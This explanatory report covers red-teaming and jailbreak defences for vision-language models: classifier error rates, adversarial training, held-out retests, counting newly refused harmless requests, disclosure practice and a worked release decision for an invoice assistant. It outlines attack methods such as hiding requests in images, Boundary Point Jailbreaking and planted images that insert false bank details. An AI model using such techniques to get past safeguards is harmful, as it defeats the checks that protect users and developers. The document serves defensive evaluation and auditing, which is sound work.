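An output classifier reads the model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. This is a natural fix for attacks such as Azulay and colleagues' visual encoding, which hides the request in pictures. The encoding can get the request past the model's refusal training and past a filter that reads typed text, but a useful answer still has to contain the harmful information. An attacker can then ask for the answer in code or in small pieces, so the retest has to include such requests.

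After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. In a later update on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic said that a different classifier would now block many fewer harmless biology requests than it had at launch.

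*A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) reports error rates for filters on a biology assistant. The best-balanced of its three strictness levels caught 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. The strictest level resisted jailbreaks better but raised more false alarms.

At the balanced level, 90% of the flagged requests were harmful, which sounds reassuring. But that figure depends on the share of harmful requests in the test, which must have been about half. Suppose only one in 1,000 real requests is harmful. Out of 1,000 requests, the filter would then flag on average

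1 × 0.60 = 0.6 harmful requests and 999 × 0.067 ≈ 67 harmless ones

so about 99% of the people it interrupted would have done nothing wrong. A developer can soften the effect by doing something milder than refusing. Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model is one example, although it works only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer.

A filter can also miss whole families of attack, as the earlier test of 11 disguises showed.

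### Training on the attacks that worked

A developer can instead train the model on the successful attacks, paired with safe answers. This changes the model itself, so it still has some effect if a filter fails or someone downloads the weights and uses them unaltered.

Chen, Liu and colleagues trained VLMs on the 30,000 attacks they had built using ARMS, and reported that the models became substantially more robust and kept their general abilities. In *A Biosecurity Agent*, training the model to prefer refusals and safe answers reduced the attack success rate from 59.7% to 3.0%. This is a much larger improvement than we would expect from the recall of the paper's filter, but attack success rate and recall measure different things, so comparing them can't show that training is the better fix.

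OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes combining robustness training with other safeguards. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with new robustness techniques, and it refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also kept its classifiers and monitoring and made the model more cautious with accounts it considered high-risk.

For most hosted products, adding a classifier is quicker than training the model further, but training is the more lasting fix. Open-weight developers have less choice, because anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out.

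### Why the old attacks are no longer a fair test

After a fix, developers should rerun the attacks that succeeded earlier to check whether an old failure has come back. OpenAI calls this regression testing and ran it on Astra with the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But rerun attacks no longer measure how often a new attacker would succeed.

Training rewards the model for handling those attacks safely, so the model may learn to recognise their layout or wording without becoming more careful about the harm. The figure of more than 99% for Fable 5 is limited in the same way, because it covers the technique that the new classifier was built to block and is weak evidence about any other.

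Random variation makes the improvement look larger still. Attacks get onto the list because they succeeded once, and some of those successes were lucky. Hughes and colleagues found that their successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when resent. A developer who reran those prompts on an unchanged model would have seemed to block about 80% of them. Auditors should therefore rerun the attacks on both the old and new models and compare the success rates.

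The retest also needs attacks that the developer didn't use for the fix. Suppose the auditors have 1,000 successful attacks from five families, such as riddles, collages and optimised images. If the developer trains on 800 chosen at random, nearly all of the other 200 will closely resemble attacks in the training data. It is better to hold back an entire family. If the success rate then falls to 3% on the four families used in training but only to 30% on the fifth, the fix has blocked some known kinds of attack but left the model vulnerable to others.

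If a developer uses one judge to choose training examples, the model may learn to write answers that this judge misclassifies. The retest therefore also needs a different judge and a new sample of human labels.

Even private attacks can lose their value if developers share them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that member companies have shared jailbreak repositories with one another. Sharing helps them fix problems sooner, but an auditor who takes attacks from a shared repository may be testing a model already trained on them. Gray Swan, which tests models for developers and the public, keeps its test items private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

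Finally, the retest needs to include an adaptive attack designed to defeat the fix, because the people who wrote the held-out attacks didn't have the fix in mind.

### Counting harmless requests newly refused

A model that refused everything would pass every retest, so each fix also needs a test on harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) builds this into a public index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

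The most useful comparison is to send the same harmless requests to the old and new versions. If the old version refuses 8 out of 1,000 and the new one refuses 21, the net increase is 13, but the fix may have caused 15 new refusals and removed two old ones. The 15 new refusals deserve a closer look because they show which customers will notice the change. If most of them involve scanned bank letters, the classifier may have learned to flag bank letters in general.

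For a VLM, some of these requests should include pictures that resemble the attacks: collages, handwriting, screenshots full of text, and documents with official stamps. Others should have no picture, and some should have a blank one, since even a blank image can make a model much stricter.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports its image test separately from its jailbreak tests. The fixed prompts in the jailbreak tests cover biology, violence and cyberattacks, and half of them came from a held-out attacker. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without production safeguards. It also excluded from training the attackers that converse with the model.

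OpenAI doesn't mention images in its description of the jailbreak tests, and the image test uses disallowed requests that OpenAI doesn't describe as jailbreaks. Readers therefore can't tell from these results how well Astra resists an image built to jailbreak it. The results may still be good news about VLM safety, since text attacks are often the easiest way to break a VLM.

The card gives more results for planted instructions, or indirect prompt injections. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of them, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Gray Swan then tested Astra, with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call other programs or operate a computer. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the rate in OpenAI's tests, at least one of 15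 attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so neither figure is wrong, but the gap is a good reason to publish an outside test next to an internal one.

According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its model card for Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. How long skilled outsiders needed is harder to compare between models than a percentage, but readers can learn more from it about a determined attacker. Anthropic has also listed in detail the cyber requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block, which gives outside testers a clear standard for success.

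Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* names the kinds of content its open models should avoid. Outside testers supply some of the comparable jailbreak figures for Google's closed models. Gray Swan's November 2026 report on Gemini 4 Neon gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The single-attempt rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None of these rates is specific to images.

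The three companies' documents therefore can't be used to rank their models by resistance to jailbreak images. A developer could improve on them with little effort by stating, for every jailbreak result, whether the attacks included images, how many attempts each attack had and whether the safeguards were on.

### What European law expects

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them and conduct and document adversarial testing. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply.

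Under the code, developers should use outside evaluators as well as internal tests. The two main exceptions are when the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer has searched properly but found nobody qualified. The code also covers the access evaluators should get and the need for testing to match the abilities of likely misusers.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has turned these expectations into an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety chapter. The EU also has models tested after release. FAR.AI does some of this testing for the EU's AI Office, according to *Adam Gleave*, AI Frontiers' short profile of FAR.AI's chief executive.

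The code focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that builds an invoice assistant would probably fall outside these rules, because its model would be too small and ordinary fraud isn't one of the four risks. It might still have duties under data protection or consumer law. Complying with the code also wouldn't show that a model resists jailbreak images, since a developer could do a great deal of adversarial testing in text.

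Companies' own safety policies fill some of the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision.

### Does red teaming reassure too much?

In a 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues reviewed the research literature on red teaming for generative AI and exercises run by companies. They found that red teams differed widely in their purpose, in what they tested and in what happened to the results. They argued that red teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as the answer to every AI risk came close to "security theater".

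Events in 2026 lend some support to this criticism. CNAS reports that in January Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute introduced a stronger black-box method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It adds noise to harmful prompts until some get through, uses the share that do as a score to improve the attack, and gradually removes the noise. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Within weeks, it was clear that the resistance seen in January was not a lasting property of AI safeguards.

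The case for red teaming is that it makes models harder to break, even if it never makes them unbreakable. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. He still saw real progress, which he attributed more to effort and investment than to models becoming more intelligent. The wide range of prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also suggests that defensive work helps, since developers wouldn't differ so much if it achieved nothing.

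Both sides are largely right, because they are talking about different uses of the results. Red teaming is very good at finding failures to fix. It becomes theatre when a company finds nothing serious and announces how many hours its testers spent but not what they were allowed to try. Readers can check for this by asking which result would have stopped the release. If no result would have, the exercise may have improved the model but had no part in the decision.

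### A worked decision

OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of a release with limits. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before other defenders, and warned that extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The company in the invented invoice assistant example has the same three choices: release, release with limits, or delay. Before testing, it writes down the maximum acceptable value for each result and gives the decision to a director who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date. The upper end of each result's 95% interval must stay within that maximum, so the assistant can't pass just because the test was small.

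After the first round, the company trains the model on some of the successful attacks and adds an output classifier. The auditors then test the full product again with new requests and with attack families that the company hasn't seen. People check all the labels.

| Result | Limit | First round | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud requests broken within ten conversations | 10% | 18 of 120 (10–22%) | 4 of 120 (1–8%) |
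| Planted images that put false bank details in an email | 5% | 6 of 30 (10–37%) | 3 of 30 (3–26%) |
| Planted images that reveal private data | 5% | 2 of 30 (2–21%) | 0 of 30 (up to 10%) |
| Harmless requests newly refused | 3% | Not applicable | 15 of 1,000 (0.9–2.5%) |

In this example, each planted image works on either all five unseen questions or none of them, so the auditors count 30 images rather than 150 attempts.

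The fraud result passes. The four remaining failures are also low in severity, because none gives more help than public templates and a document editor would. When the auditors reran the original attacks, only one request in 120 still jailbroke the model. Reporting only that figure would have made the failure rate look like a quarter of what the new attacks suggest.

The false bank details clearly fail. The private-data result fails too, even though no attack succeeded, because 30 images are too few. By the rule of three, the auditors would need about 60 images without a successful attack to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 5%.

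These results rule out a full launch. They don't yet justify a launch without email drafting either, because a planted image might still get false bank details into an answer on the customer's screen. The company turns off drafting and stops the assistant from quoting payment details, having it direct customers to the original document instead. The changed assistant needs its own test. The auditors try 60 new planted images, and none gets false bank details into an answer. Zero successes in 60 attempts is just enough to meet the 5% limit. Private data could still appear in an answer, but only to the customer who uploaded it, and the assistant has no way to send it elsewhere.

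The director approves a release with limits. Email drafting stays off until at least 60 new attack images of each kind have failed, including some from an attacker who knows about the fixes. The company also limits how many conversations a new account can have and reviews flagged accounts daily. The new refusals are acceptable but will be noticeable. If customers send 10,000 harmless requests a day, the new version will refuse about 150 that the old one would have answered.

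A few other results would have changed the decision. If one of the four fraud failures had given expert help that no other tool provides, and the company had no quick fix, the director should have delayed the launch despite the low rate. The director should also have delayed it if planted images had still worked with drafting off. If none of 60 images of each kind had worked with drafting on, a full launch would have been reasonable.

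### What goes in the audit report

MLCommons (2026) argues that benchmark developers need to be able to justify their coverage, reproduce the test and explain how the model fails. An audit report should let readers check the same things. But a complete record of a jailbreak audit is also a collection of working attacks, so auditors need to write two versions.

| Part | Public version | Private version |
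|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, test dates and whether safeguards were on | Filter settings and image processing |
| Scope | Attackers, budgets, kinds of harm and what the auditors left out | Full wording of the requests |
| Attacks | Families, attempts per request and which families the developer had trained on | Prompts, images and code |
| Results | Rates with intervals, controls and the judge's error rates | Harmful answers |
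| Failed attacks | Checks that the attacks worked on a weaker model | Logs and loss curves |
| Findings | Severity, likely cause and whether a fix exists | Steps to reproduce each failure |
| Fixes | Held-out results and harmless requests newly refused | Attacks that still work |
| Independence | Who paid, what access the auditors had and what the developer asked them to remove | Correspondence about disputed findings |

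The last row matters because developers and auditors often disagree about severity. The public version can give both scores and the reason for the difference.

### Reporting failures privately

Auditors working for the developer usually have an agreed way to report a jailbreak, but outsiders often don't. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks. Their programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks required researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements that covered even problems the company had already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 required no such agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. When Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak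 that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

Both writers find and report jailbreaks themselves, so they see the problem from the researcher's side, but their argument about incentives is hard to dismiss. A developer that grades reports about its own model has a reason to understate their severity, and one that fears lawsuits may prefer to keep no record. The writers want developers to publish their severity rules, allow appeals to an independent expert and, eventually, let an outside clearing house handle reports. The CERT Coordination Center has played this role in software security since 1988. It passes reports to the affected companies, allows time for a fix and then helps to publish the flaw.

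The full prompts, attack images and harmful answers should stay private, and auditors should send them only through a secure channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or an agreed period has passed. Researchers should also be able to tell governments and other affected developers before then.

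When a jailbreak image transfers to other models, it is especially important to tell their developers too. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that researchers often report a flaw to only one company when it affects several. If auditors build an image on an open model and it works on two commercial products, they need to notify at least three developers. CRFM proposes a standard report form and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes FLARE-AI, an early tool meant to get reports to the right people.

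Deciding when to publish a weakness is harder for open-weight models, because a fix reaches only the people who install it. If the auditors waited for everyone to update, they would never publish. Instead, they can agree on a date with the developer, warn the largest companies that use the model, and then publish the kind of weakness and the available protections without releasing the attack image.
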